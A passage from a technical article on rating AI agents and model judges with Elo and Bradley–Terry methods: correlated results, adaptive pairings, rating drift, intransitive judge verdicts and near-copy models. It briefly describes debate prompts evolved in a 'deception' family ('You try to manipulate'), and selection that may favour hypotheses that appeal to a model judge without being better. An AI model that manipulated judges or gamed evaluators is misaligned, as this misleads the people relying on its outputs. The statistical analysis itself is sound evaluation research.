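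Another option is to merge closely related results before fitting. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) runs each match in four configurations of sides and speaking order, and combines the judge's log-probabilities to pick one winner. *CoArena* enters one consensus result when several people judge the same match. Merging removes the dependence between repeated results from one match, but matches between different pairs of agents still share topics, so the organiser also needs to cluster on topics.

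### Modelling the correlation

Statisticians have also built correlation into the model itself. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews this work, much of which concerns people who each compare every pair in a set of objects. One approach gives every object a separate strength for each person. If we replace people with topics, agent $i$ has the strength

$$\theta_{it} = \theta_i + u_{it}$$

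on topic $t$. The term $u_{it}$ is a random effect, a draw from a bell curve that shifts the agent's strength in all its debates on that topic. Two debates on a topic are then correlated if they have an agent in common.

This model can show how much topics matter and which agents tend to do well on the same ones. In Cattelan's example, 303 students compared six universities where they might study abroad. Students who strongly preferred Barcelona also tended to prefer Milan, with an estimated correlation of 0.72. The data don't fully determine these correlations, because comparisons reveal only differences between the universities. The correlation between Paris and St. Gallen could be −0.50 or −0.69, depending on an arbitrary constraint, and both fit the data equally well.

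The main obstacle is computation. The random effects are unobserved, so the likelihood has to average over all their possible values. For seven agents, this takes a six-dimensional integral for each topic. In a version of the model based on the normal curve, the alternative is to compute the joint probability of all 21 results on a topic, which takes a 21-dimensional integral. One standard algorithm that Cattelan discusses handles at most 20 dimensions and is already very slow at 20.

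Pairwise likelihood avoids the large integrals by multiplying together the joint probability of each pair of results on a topic, instead of computing the joint probability of all 21. There are 210 pairs per topic, or 4,200 in the whole tournament, and each needs only a two-dimensional integral. Because each result appears in 20 pairs, the usual error bars would be wrong, so the method computes them with a sandwich formula that treats topics as clusters.

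Cattelan tested the method in simulations with four objects and 100 judges. In a simple setting, it did about as well as the full likelihood. In a harder one, the full likelihood performed best, although fitting it sometimes failed. The average pairwise estimate was off by at most 16%, compared with 44% for another common shortcut.

Cattelan and Varin (2010), in *A Model for Correlated Paired Comparison Data*, address a different question, which is whether certain traits make competitors stronger. They write a team's strength as

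$$\lambda_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + u_i$$

where $x_i$ lists its traits, $\beta$ gives their effects, and $u_i$ is a random effect, with variance $\sigma^2$, for everything else about the team. All of a team's matches share $u_i$. The underlying performance differences in two matches with a common team have a correlation of $\sigma^2/(1 + 2\sigma^2)$, measured from that team's side. The full likelihood needs one integral with as many dimensions as there are teams, so Cattelan and Varin use pairwise likelihood here too.

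They applied the model to 182 matches among 14 Italian volleyball teams and estimated $\sigma$ at 0.379, which gives a correlation of about 0.11. When matches were assumed to be independent, teams with older players seemed significantly stronger, with an effect of 0.136 and a standard error of 0.059. With the random effect, the estimate was 0.149, but it was no longer significant because its standard error rose to 0.105. The standard error rose because there were only 14 teams whose ages could be compared. The standard error of the home advantage hardly changed, because every team played both at home and away.

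This random effect would not change an ordinary Elo table, because each agent's own rating already includes $u_i$. It matters for general claims, such as that agents with search tools debate better than agents without them. If three of the seven agents have search tools, that comparison is still based on only seven agents, even with 420 debates.

### When the ranking survives

Rankings often stay the same after these corrections, so someone who prefers simple error bars could reasonably say that the extra work changed nothing. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of research ideas, is the clearest example. Four models each read 200 small groups of related papers and wrote one testable proposal per group. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged every pair of proposals within each group, 1,200 pairs in total, in both orders.

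Wang and colleagues counted the two orders as one case. The judge picked the same winner both times in 950 cases, and they used only those cases to compute the ratings. They computed intervals in two ways, by resampling the 1,200 pairs and by resampling the 200 groups of papers. The table shows their results converted to rating points.

| Model | Rating relative to the average | Interval width, resampling pairs | Interval width, resampling groups | Increase |
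|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +219 | 47 | 52 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +129 | 43 | 52 | 22% |
| GLM-5 | −127 | 43 | 54 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −222 | 48 | 58 | 20% |

The intervals grew by 11 to 27%, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples with either method. The smallest gap between neighbouring ratings was about 90 points, far larger than the error bars, so the error bars could grow without changing the order.

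Each model had at most three comparisons per group of papers, so even these increases imply correlations of very roughly 0.15 to 0.4. One likely reason for the correlation is that each model used the same proposal in all its comparisons, so a good proposal could win them all. With 20 models, each would have had 19 comparisons per group, and a correlation of 0.25 would have more than doubled the width of the intervals. Results may be less correlated for debaters that write new speeches for each opponent.

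Close rankings are much less secure. If correct error bars are 22% wider than the ordinary ones, a rating gap of 1.96 to 2.40 ordinary standard errors is no longer statistically significant. In RankJudge, the judges ranked third to sixth have ratings of 1724, 1713, 1706 and 1695, each with an interval of about ±50 points, so their order is uncertain even after clustering.

Making many comparisons also weakens the evidence for close rankings. Chandrahas compared the published scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. This analysis treated the questions as independent. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found five significant differences out of 15, of which three remained significant after a similar correction. One of those three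 was no longer significant in a second analysis that also modelled the groups of questions, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

Resampling also can't reveal errors that all the matches share. Wang and colleagues had a second judge model repeat every comparison, and it produced the same ranking. They also counted all 250 cases without a consistent winner as wins for the lower-ranked model. GPT-5.2 then lost to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 90 to 110, and GLM-5 lost to DeepSeek-V3.2 by 93 to 107, while the top two stayed clearly ahead of the bottom two. This test is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the order within each half depends on how the judge's inconsistent verdicts are counted, even though that order appeared in all 10,000 resamples.

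## Tournaments that choose their own pairings and add new entrants

A tournament with 35 agents has 595 possible pairs. Few organisers can run them all, and many use earlier results to choose the next pairings. This adaptive pairing requires fewer matches, but luck in the early results then affects the pairings as well as the ratings. Some tournaments also build new entrants from the winners, so the field depends on earlier results too.

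The Swiss tournament is the oldest format that chooses pairings from earlier results. Chess organisers use it when a field is too large for everyone to play everyone else. Each round pairs competitors who have similar scores and haven't played each other yet. Other organisers match agents by current rating. Some give extra matches to the leaders, because their order matters most, and to newcomers, because their strength is least certain.

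### Why close matches are worth more

When a heavy favourite wins, we learn little, because we expected it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a match adds $E(1-E)$ to the information about the gap between the two agents, which is largest when the agents are equally strong.

| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score | Information, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 73% |
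| 400 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 600 | 0.97 | 12% |

Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, compared ways of pairing texts in simulations with 1,000 texts, each with a hidden bias score from 1 to 1,000. The simulated judge picked the more biased text 80% of the time when the scores differed by 90, and at most 99% of the time however large the difference. In some runs it also misread up to 200 of the texts by 200 points. Matching texts with similar Elo ratings consistently gave better rankings than random matching.

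With 24 rounds, or 12,000 of the 499,500 possible comparisons, the ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the hidden scores. When Haak and Schaer instead began dropping the highest and lowest texts after eight rounds, the correlation was 0.89 with only 4,759 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry batch fit beat the online Elo ratings in every set-up, even though those ratings had determined the pairings. An organiser can therefore use online ratings to choose matches and a batch fit to report the result.

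### A Swiss tournament of debate strategies

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, from October 2025, uses Swiss tournaments to evolve debate strategies. Its system, DebateQD, rates prompts that tell a debater how to argue. It starts with 35 short prompts in seven categories, such as rationality, authority and deception. Two copies of a Qwen 2.5 model read a story and defend opposite answers to a question about it, each following its own prompt. The judge, from the same model family, sees only the debate.

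With $N$ prompts, the tournament lasts $\log_2 N$ rounds, rounded up. For 35 prompts, that is six rounds of at most 17 matches each, or at most 102 matches, compared with 595 if every pair met once. Each match consists of four debates, which swap sides and speaking order. The prompt with the higher total log-probability from the judge across the four debates earns one point. The next round pairs each prompt with the closest-ranked opponent it hasn't met.

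Adding log-probabilities heavily penalises a single lopsided loss. A prompt that gets 70% from the judge in three debates and 2% in the fourth loses the match, even though it averages 53%. The points determine the pairings, while the ratings come from a batch fit to the whole match history, with the judge's probabilities used as fractional results.

After each tournament, the lower half of each family drops out, and a model writes replacements inspired by the survivors. This continues for 20 generations. Ratings rose steeply in the early generations and more slowly afterwards, but part of the rise did not come from better strategies. The paper prints the deception family's prompts at several points in one run, and one of the original prompts, "You try to manipulate", survived unchanged for at least 15 generations.

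| Generation | Rating of the unchanged prompt | Best other prompt in the family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 484 |
| 5 | 586 | 623 |
| 10 | 622 | 620 |
| 15 | 628 | 645 |

The unchanged prompt gained 142 points, even though the model following it also stayed the same. This is probably because the fit starts every rating at 400, so when some prompts fall below that level, the survivors end up above it. At generation 15, the best evolved prompt was only 17 points ahead of the unchanged one, which gives it an expected score of 0.52 against it. This result comes from one family in one run, but it shows why an organiser should keep some unchanged entrants in the pool for comparison.

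DebateQD's strategies also had an average Elo rating of 544, against 412 for strategies that a model wrote without any selection. The 32% gain that the paper reports is meaningless because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. If both groups were rated in one pool, the 132-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 0.68 for DebateQD's strategies against the others.

The judge's accuracy on new questions is better evidence, and in one experiment it had a correlation of 0.892 with the ratings. That experiment included a family of deliberately inept prompts, for which DebateQD kept the losers instead of the winners. These prompts widen the range of both measures, so the correlation among serious strategies could be lower.

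### Does the likelihood stay valid?

If the pairings depend on earlier results, the record that a batch fit has to explain includes the organiser's choices as well as the outcomes. Let $c_k$ be the pair chosen for match $k$ and $H_{k-1}$ the record before that match. The probability of the whole record is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{N} P(c_k \mid H_{k-1})\; P(S_k \mid \theta, c_k)$$

The first factor is the pairing rule, which uses the record but not the true strengths $\theta$, because the organiser doesn't know them. This factor is therefore the same for every candidate list of strengths and doesn't affect which list fits best. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the organiser can fit the ratings as if the pairings had been fixed in advance.

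This argument requires a complete record. It fails if an organiser reads the debates and gives easier opponents to agents that argued well but lost, because the pairings then carry information about strength that the results don't contain. It also fails if the organiser deletes matches after seeing who won.

Even with a valid likelihood, the estimates can be biased in a short tournament. Suppose newcomers are as strong as their opponents, and only those that win their first match get a second. Half of them lose their only match, a quarter win one of two, and a quarter win both. Their average win rate is 37.5%, although they had a 50% chance of winning each match.

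Ordinary error bars leave out this effect because they are calculated as if the number of matches and the opponents were fixed. The effect shrinks as every entrant plays more matches. In a short tournament, the organiser can estimate the size of the effect by simulating the whole event many times, using the fitted ratings and the pairing rule.

### Why online ratings spread too far

Online Elo has a further problem when agents meet opponents with the same rating. The winner gains $K/2$ points and the loser drops $K/2$. If both started at a distance $d$ from the pool's average, the sum of their squared distances changes by

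$$(d + K/2)^2 + (d - K/2)^2 - 2d^2 = K^2/2$$

The spread of the ratings therefore grows no matter who wins. At $K = 32$, if every agent plays one opponent with the same rating per round, the variance grows by 256 per round. Starting from equal ratings, the standard deviation reaches 80 points after 25 rounds and 160 after 100, even if all the agents are equally strong. With random pairing, the standard deviation would level off at about 53 points, because overrated agents would keep meeting lower-rated ones and scoring less than predicted. In real pools, an opponent with exactly the same rating isn't always available, so the growth is usually slower.

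Researchers in educational testing know the effect well, because learning software often treats an exercise as the pupil's opponent. In *Keeping Elo alive*, Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025) simulated 1,000 pupils and 200 exercises whose true strengths never changed. With random pairing, the ratings settled. When the software chose exercises by current rating and updated the ratings of both pupil and exercise, the pupils' ratings kept spreading apart throughout the 1,000 answers each pupil gave. They spread faster with a larger $K$, and fastest when the software aimed to give pupils an even chance of answering correctly.

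This happens because errors in the ratings influence the pairings. Strong pupils tend to get exercises whose ratings are currently too high, so they solve them more often than predicted and gain points. The excess spread disappeared when Bolsinova and colleagues based the pairings on true strengths instead, and also when they fixed the exercises' ratings at their true difficulty, which anchors the scale.

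Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, found similar growth in the ratings of subtraction exercises on Math Garden, a Dutch site for practising arithmetic, between 2013 and 2017. The exercises kept their ranking, but ratings from different dates were hard to compare. *Tracking a multitude of abilities as they develop* notes that forecasts also become less accurate, because predicted chances are too high when above one half and too low when below it.

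The effect can be small in practice. Bolsinova and colleagues cite an increase of about 3% in the spread of pupils' abilities over four years of real use, and suggest that small K-factors for exercises help explain why it was so small. They propose a remedy, parallel Elo, which keeps two ratings for each competitor. One set of ratings determines the pairing, and the match updates the other set. This makes the errors in the two sets independent, so the spread settles, although this took about five times as long as with random pairing.

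Few debate tournaments last long enough for the excess spread to build up as it did in the simulation. A batch fit avoids the problem by recalculating every rating from the full record.

Matching by rating does help newcomers by correcting their ratings fairly quickly. Bodwin and Zhang (2022), in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, point out that a misrated player's expected gain is largest against a correctly rated opponent halfway between the player's current rating and true strength. With $K = 32$, a newcomer that enters at 1200 but has a true strength of 1600 gains an average of 16.6 points against an opponent rated 1400, 13.1 against one rated 1200 and 6.7 against one rated 1000. Slightly stronger opponents would therefore correct the error faster than opponents near its current rating.

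### When the model is wrong, pairings change the ranking

So far, a single strength value per agent has been enough to explain the results. If it isn't, the choice of pairings can change the agents' ranking, no matter how many matches they play.

Suppose A beats B 45% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. No three ratings can reproduce all of these figures. If every pair meets equally often, a batch fit ranks the agents by total score and puts A about 26 Elo points ahead of B. If 80% of the matches are between A and B, and the other two pairs get 10% each, the fit puts B about 25 points ahead of A.

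Both rankings are calculated correctly. In the first, A gains mostly from its lopsided record against C, while in the second, B gains mostly from beating its closest rival. A tournament that favours matches between leaders moves towards the second ranking, usually without anyone having decided that the ratings should measure this. More matches under the same pairing rule make the ratings more precise but do not change what they measure.

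### How Co-Scientist runs its tournament

Google's Co-Scientist chooses pairings adaptively and adds new entrants built from earlier winners. A scientist describes a research goal, and the system writes, reviews and ranks hypotheses about it. Gottweis and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 models for every role.

1. One role writes hypotheses, using web searches and simulated discussions between experts. Another reviews them and filters out those that are flawed or unsafe.
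2. Each hypothesis that passes enters the tournament with a rating of 1200.
3. A ranking role picks two hypotheses, compares them and updates their ratings. Leading hypotheses get a debate of several turns, typically three to five, while the rest get a single-turn comparison.
4. An evolution role writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the top ones. It never edits or replaces an old hypothesis, so each new one has to earn its place from 1200.
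5. A meta-review role summarises the recurring criticisms from the reviews and debates. The system adds this summary to the prompts of the other roles for the next round.

Under the published prompt, one model writes the whole debate as a panel of experts without a prior preference, then names the better hypothesis, with no separate judge. Its input also includes the earlier reviews of both hypotheses.

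Gottweis and colleagues include pseudocode for each role, but the rating update is only an instruction to calculate new ratings from the outcome, with no K-factor. Without the K-factor, we can't tell how much of a rating is luck or how many wins a newcomer needs to reach the top. Rising from 1200 to 1500 takes at least ten wins at $K = 32$ and at least 31 at $K = 10$.

The system favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and top-ranked ones, although the pseudocode mentions similar ratings instead of similar content. Pairing similar hypotheses helps choose the best version of an idea but makes it harder to compare different ideas. Suppose two families of hypotheses play 200 matches, only 10 of them between families. Even a batch fit would estimate the rating gap between the families with a standard error of at least 110 points. With random pairing, about half of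 the matches would be between families, and the standard error would be about 34 points.

The ratings also combine results from two different contests, single-turn comparisons and debates, on one scale. In tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the single-turn prompt favoured whichever hypothesis was presented second, while the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. The two prompts were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but the debate prompt was better on pairs of highly rated hypotheses. It therefore makes sense to reserve the longer debates for top-rated hypotheses, but a promising new hypothesis may first have to get through the more biased single-turn comparisons.

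### The rise over ten time periods

Gottweis and colleagues measured progress on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine. For each goal, they sorted the hypotheses into ten groups by when the system had written them. They took the highest rating in each group and the average of its top ten ratings, and averaged both figures over all the goals. Both rose steadily from the first group to the last, with no sign of levelling off.

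They read this as the hypotheses getting better with more computing time. The ratings support a narrower claim, that the best later hypotheses tended to beat the best earlier ones in the system's own comparisons. If both sides of a match use the same $K$ and no hypothesis leaves, the pool's average stays at 1200, so the rise isn't just a drift of the whole scale. Late hypotheses also had less time to climb, which makes the rise somewhat more impressive.

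But a later hypothesis can win without being better science. Its parents were entries the ranking role already preferred, and it inherits their features, including any that appeal to the judge without adding scientific value. The writers also receive a meta-review summary of criticisms from earlier reviews and debates, so they can address those criticisms in advance. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system doesn't directly optimise Elo, but choosing parents by rating and feeding back criticism both push it towards higher ratings.

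In one DebateQD experiment, prompts in the rationality family grew from about 10 words to more than 200 over 20 generations of selection. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* suggests that longer prompts may allow better instructions, but also that model judges favour length.

Questions with known answers help separate quality from appeal. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist questions from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. The ratings therefore track correctness to some extent, at least where a correct answer exists.

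The same test suggests that ratings exaggerate the benefit of evolution. An evolved answer ranked first on 134 of 150 questions. On those 134, the best evolved answer was correct 75.4% of the time and the best original answer 70.9%, a difference of six questions. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −2 to 11 percentage points. Evolved answers ranked first far more often than their accuracy can explain, perhaps partly because there were more of them.

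The evidence is a little better on a second task, in which the system tried to rediscover hypotheses from recent papers without access to them. Evolution raised the average score of the best hypothesis from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, with an interval for the gain of 0.05 to 1.7. Some of the rise in ratings probably reflects better hypotheses, but we can't tell how much.

### Against other models, and before human experts

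For a harder comparison, seven biomedical experts wrote 15 research goals and gave their best guess at a solution to each. A tournament compared these guesses with hypotheses from Co-Scientist and answers from five other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist's ratings started lower but eventually passed all the others. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 remained competitive with much less computing time. Co-Scientist also refined the experts' guesses, and the refined versions rose above its own hypotheses in the ratings.

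This comparison favours Co-Scientist because its hypotheses were developed with feedback from the system that rated them, and because its rating is for the best of many attempts. By Liu, Mang and colleagues' measure, making ten attempts instead of one adds 400 points if the judge is consistent. A fairer test would let each of the other models make the same number of attempts and enter its best.

Gottweis and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by having four other judge models rank the outputs of four systems on the same 15 goals. All four judges ranked Co-Scientist highest on average. Two were Gemini models and two came from OpenAI, so the preference isn't limited to Google's models, although all four could share a bias toward long, detailed proposals.

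Human experts gave much weaker support. For 11 of the goals, the experts who wrote them ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist, two Gemini models and o1 without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, where 1 is best and 2.5 is the midpoint. It also had the highest ratings out of 5 for novelty (3.64) and impact (3.09).

An average rank of 2.36 over 11 goals is hardly distinguishable from chance, and 11 goals are too few to confirm an advantage or rule one out. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random, a given system would have done at least this well about 40% of the time, and the best of the four would typically have averaged about 2.1. Gottweis and colleagues describe the expert preferences as consistent with the Elo ratings but call for larger studies.

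Laboratory results provide evidence independent of the tournament's judging. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists chose five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked proposals, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. The system's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria also matched a discovery that researchers had not yet published. These results show that some highly rated hypotheses were good, but nobody tested a comparable set of low-rated ones, so it remains unclear how well the ratings predict success.

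An organiser could test the rise more directly using the 203 research goals. For each goal, they could take the best hypothesis from the first tenth of the run and the best from the last tenth, edit them to the same length and format, and ask an expert outside the project to choose between them. One comparison per goal would estimate the gap to within about 48 Elo points.

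## Whether one number per agent is enough

Running more matches makes ratings more precise, but it doesn't help if no set of ratings with one number per agent can reproduce the pattern of results. In a debate, for example, an agent that relies on statistics might beat an eloquent agent but lose to one that checks every source, while the eloquent agent beats the source-checker. How much such a pattern distorts the ratings depends on which of three conditions the results still meet.

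### Three conditions on the win rates

Weak stochastic transitivity, the mildest condition, requires that the agents can be ordered so that each wins at least half its matches against any agent below it. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires each agent to do at least as well as any lower one against every opponent. Additivity, the strictest condition, is what the Bradley–Terry model assumes. It requires the log-odds of A beating C to equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. Results that meet a stricter condition always meet the milder ones.

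Suppose A beats B in 60% of their matches, and B beats C in 60% of theirs. A's record against C then determines which conditions hold.

| A's win rate against C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | no | no | no |
| 55% | yes | no | no |
| 65% | yes | yes | no |
| 69% | yes | yes | yes |

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Elo forecasts that A will beat C 69% of the time, because the odds of 1.5 to 1 in each pairing multiply to 2.25 to 1. A system based on the normal curve also forecasts 69%, so switching to it wouldn't account for an actual rate of 65%. If the actual rate is 55%, A still beats both of the others, but B does better against C than A does. If it is 45%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking of the three is correct.

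When A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 55%, a batch fit with equal numbers of matches per pair puts the agents in the right order, with 35 points between neighbours. But it forecasts 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C, so it predicts that A against C is the most lopsided pairing when it is actually the closest.

### A cycle in three matches

Let A, B and C all start at 1200, with $K = 32$.

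| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 1200.0 |
| A beats B | 1216.0 | 1184.0 | 1200.0 |
| B beats C | 1216.0 | 1200.7 | 1183.3 |
| C beats A | 1198.5 | 1200.7 | 1200.8 |

The ratings end within about 2 points of each other, as they would for rock, paper and scissors. Three equally strong agents that won and lost by luck would get the same ratings, so the ratings alone can't distinguish a cycle from luck. This matters to anyone choosing an agent to debate B, since in a perfect cycle A would beat B every time.

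Adding a copy of one agent can also break the tie. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* describes a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, and then adds an exact copy of C. B now has two opponents it nearly always beats, and A has two it nearly always loses to. If all pairs meet equally often, a batch fit rates B about 180 points above A. These ratings give A a 26% chance of beating B, although A wins 99% of their matches. An organiser who enters several versions of one model could cause this error by accident.

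### When the schedule decides the ranking

The schedule can change the ranking too, as in the earlier example with extra matches between the leaders. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that, whenever additivity fails, at least two schedules lead to different ratings. Each fixed schedule that links all the agents has exactly one set of ratings at which every agent's Elo updates average to zero.

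The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of matches links any two agents, so the rating gap between two agents that met matches the log-odds of their win rate. In the trio, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. If A meets only B, and B also meets C, A finishes 141 points above C. If A and B each meet only C, A finishes 35 points above C and B finishes 70 points above C. B then outranks A, even though A would beat B 60% of the time.

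Tang, Wang and Jin prove that, if the organiser draws opponents uniformly at random, a batch Elo fit with unlimited data ranks the agents by their average win rates. The fit sets each agent's expected points equal to its actual points. When everyone faces the same mix of opponents, expected points rise with the rating, so a higher win rate means a higher rating. Under strong transitivity, the better agent never has the lower win rate, so Elo recovers the true order even if its forecasts for individual pairs are inaccurate.

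The same reasoning explains why a batch fit to a full round robin ranks the agents by total score.

Weak transitivity is not enough for this guarantee. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) study trios in which A narrowly beats both of the others, while B beats C easily. If A wins 55% of its matches against each opponent and B wins 95% against C, B has more wins in total, so the batch fit puts B 77 points ahead of A, even though A usually beats B. A would have to win more than 65% of its matches against both opponents to come first.

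Even strong transitivity does not guarantee a correct ranking if the schedule is lopsided. In an example by Tang, Wang and Jin, five agents meet strong transitivity, and the second would beat the third 60% of the time. But the second agent plays only the first and the fourth, while the third plays only the fifth and beats it 99% of the time. The second agent would beat the fifth just as often, but they never play. With unlimited data, the third agent's fitted rating is about 640 points higher than the second's. In a simulation with 10,000 matches, the bootstrap intervals of these two agents did not come close to overlapping, so the error bars would not have revealed the mistake.

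### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares two models' answers to the same instruction. For each instruction, the study checked whether the judge's preferences among three models' answers formed a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, this happened on 4.0% of instructions when the models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar in quality.

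With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, cycles appeared 21–23% of the time for every trio tested. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so this judge's preferences had hardly any consistent order. Position bias explains some of the cycles, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on instructions where swapping the answers didn't change its verdicts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict made cycles more common.

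Other researchers have found similar differences between judges. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a paper on using models to set priorities, reviews earlier work and reports that cycles are common, vary with the model and the task, and get worse with weaker judges. Qian and colleagues add that win-or-loss scoring generally improves most on probabilities for the judges with more cycles.

Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no cycles among the 1,140 possible trios once they averaged win rates over many instructions. Additivity failed only slightly. GPT-4-Turbo broke even with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under additivity, GPT-4-Turbo should also have scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%.

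Strong transitivity failed more visibly. If it held, ranking the models by their win rates against a single baseline would give the same order whichever baseline was used. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only four models kept the same rank throughout. On average, two of these rankings gave 61% of the models the same position. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because models of nearly equal strength can swap places by chance.

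They recommend having every model play every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. When both methods corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, this ranking was slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's human votes than AlpacaEval's, which compares every model with a single baseline. Kendall's rank correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, so the number of model pairs ranked in a different order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. The length correction made a much bigger difference, reducing the disagreements from 35 to 17 with a single baseline.

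A full round robin needs many more matches as models are added, so Xu and colleagues also propose a Swiss-style method. It chooses a new model's next opponent based on the model's fitted strength so far, which narrows down its place much as a binary search would. Joining a leaderboard of 20 takes 5 opponents instead of 19. By Hamilton and colleagues' theorem, the two schedules can give different ratings, but here both agreed with human votes about equally well.

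Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a far higher figure, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but they measure something different, the share of answers that belong to a cyclic group. They count a pair as a tie if the judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places. If A beats B and C ties with both, all three answers count. They also fine-tuned a smaller judge on data without the preferences that caused such groups. Compared with training on the unfiltered data, this reduced the share from 64% to 50% but raised agreement with human raters by only 0.6%, so cycles were apparently not the main reason this judge disagreed with people.

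### A debate tournament with almost no cycles

Averaged results from debates can be just as orderly. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) had 11 models debate 50 exam questions. One model defended the official answer and the other argued for an alternative, and then they swapped roles, so each of the 55 pairs met 100 times. GPT-4o judged the debates without knowing which answer was official.

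Cao and Zhao found one marginal violation of transitivity in the combined results. A few small cycles appeared when they counted only the defenders' or only the challengers' records. They found no violations in a second tournament on questions from GPQA.

The rating gaps also look about right, at least at the extremes. A batch fit to the published win totals puts the strongest model, DeepSeek V3, roughly 400 points above the weakest, Mistral 7B, which means Mistral 7B should win about 9% of the debates between them. It won 10% of those in which it defended the official answer. This is only a loose check, because it covers one pair in one role.

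This tournament was also an easy test of transitivity. The models' totals ranged from 230 to 759 wins in 1,000 debates, and cycles are unlikely among agents that differ so much in strength. Versions of one agent would be closer in strength, and they pose a further problem for additivity.

### Near-copies

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether one rating per model can describe votes between relatives, such as two versions of GPT-4. They used the record of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

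$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

The multiplier $k$ is 1 for unrelated models. A higher value means votes between two models are more lopsided than their ratings imply. Bakshi and colleagues labelled every pair before looking at the votes, left out ties and estimated a separate $k$ for each kind of related pair.

| Pair | Multiplier | 95% interval |
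|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a forecast of 70% into 76%. In one pair of models that differ in size, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models imply 60.3%. The larger model's lead is 105 Elo points based on direct votes and 73 based on results against shared opponents.

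Correlated noise could explain the pattern. Suppose that the appeal of an answer is the model's strength plus a random part that varies from vote to vote. Two versions of a model share much of the random part, for example because they do well on the same prompts. The shared part cancels when a voter compares them, so the difference in strength decides the vote more often. If the random parts of two relatives have correlation $\rho$, and those of unrelated models have none, then

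$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

and a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. Bakshi and colleagues note that the votes don't prove this mechanism. Voters may also compare near-identical answers on the few details in which they differ, and similarity of wording did predict how lopsided the votes were.

This pattern violates strong transitivity as well as additivity. Suppose a new version of an agent beats the old version 60% of the time, and the old version wins half its matches against an unrelated agent. Strong transitivity then requires the new version to beat the unrelated agent at least 60% of the time. With a multiplier of 1.37, it wins only 57% of the time.

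The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Counting ties as half wins lowers the multiplier for versions to 1.19. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the three multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the correction on older votes and applied it unchanged to newer models, the improvement in win forecasts was too small to establish.

In many debate tournaments, the agents are near-copies of each other, such as one model with different prompts, memories or token budgets. If debates behave like chat votes, Elo will understate how often the better of two such agents beats the other. An organiser who needs that win rate should match the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points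 no matter how many they collected.

### The case for a single rating

Additivity fails almost everywhere researchers have tested it with enough data. Tang, Wang and Jin split each match record in half at random and fitted ratings to one half. They then fitted a new Bradley–Terry model to the other half and checked whether adding the first set of ratings improved the fit. If the model is true, the added ratings can help only by chance. They rejected Bradley–Terry for all eight records, which included chess, Go, tennis and 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena votes.

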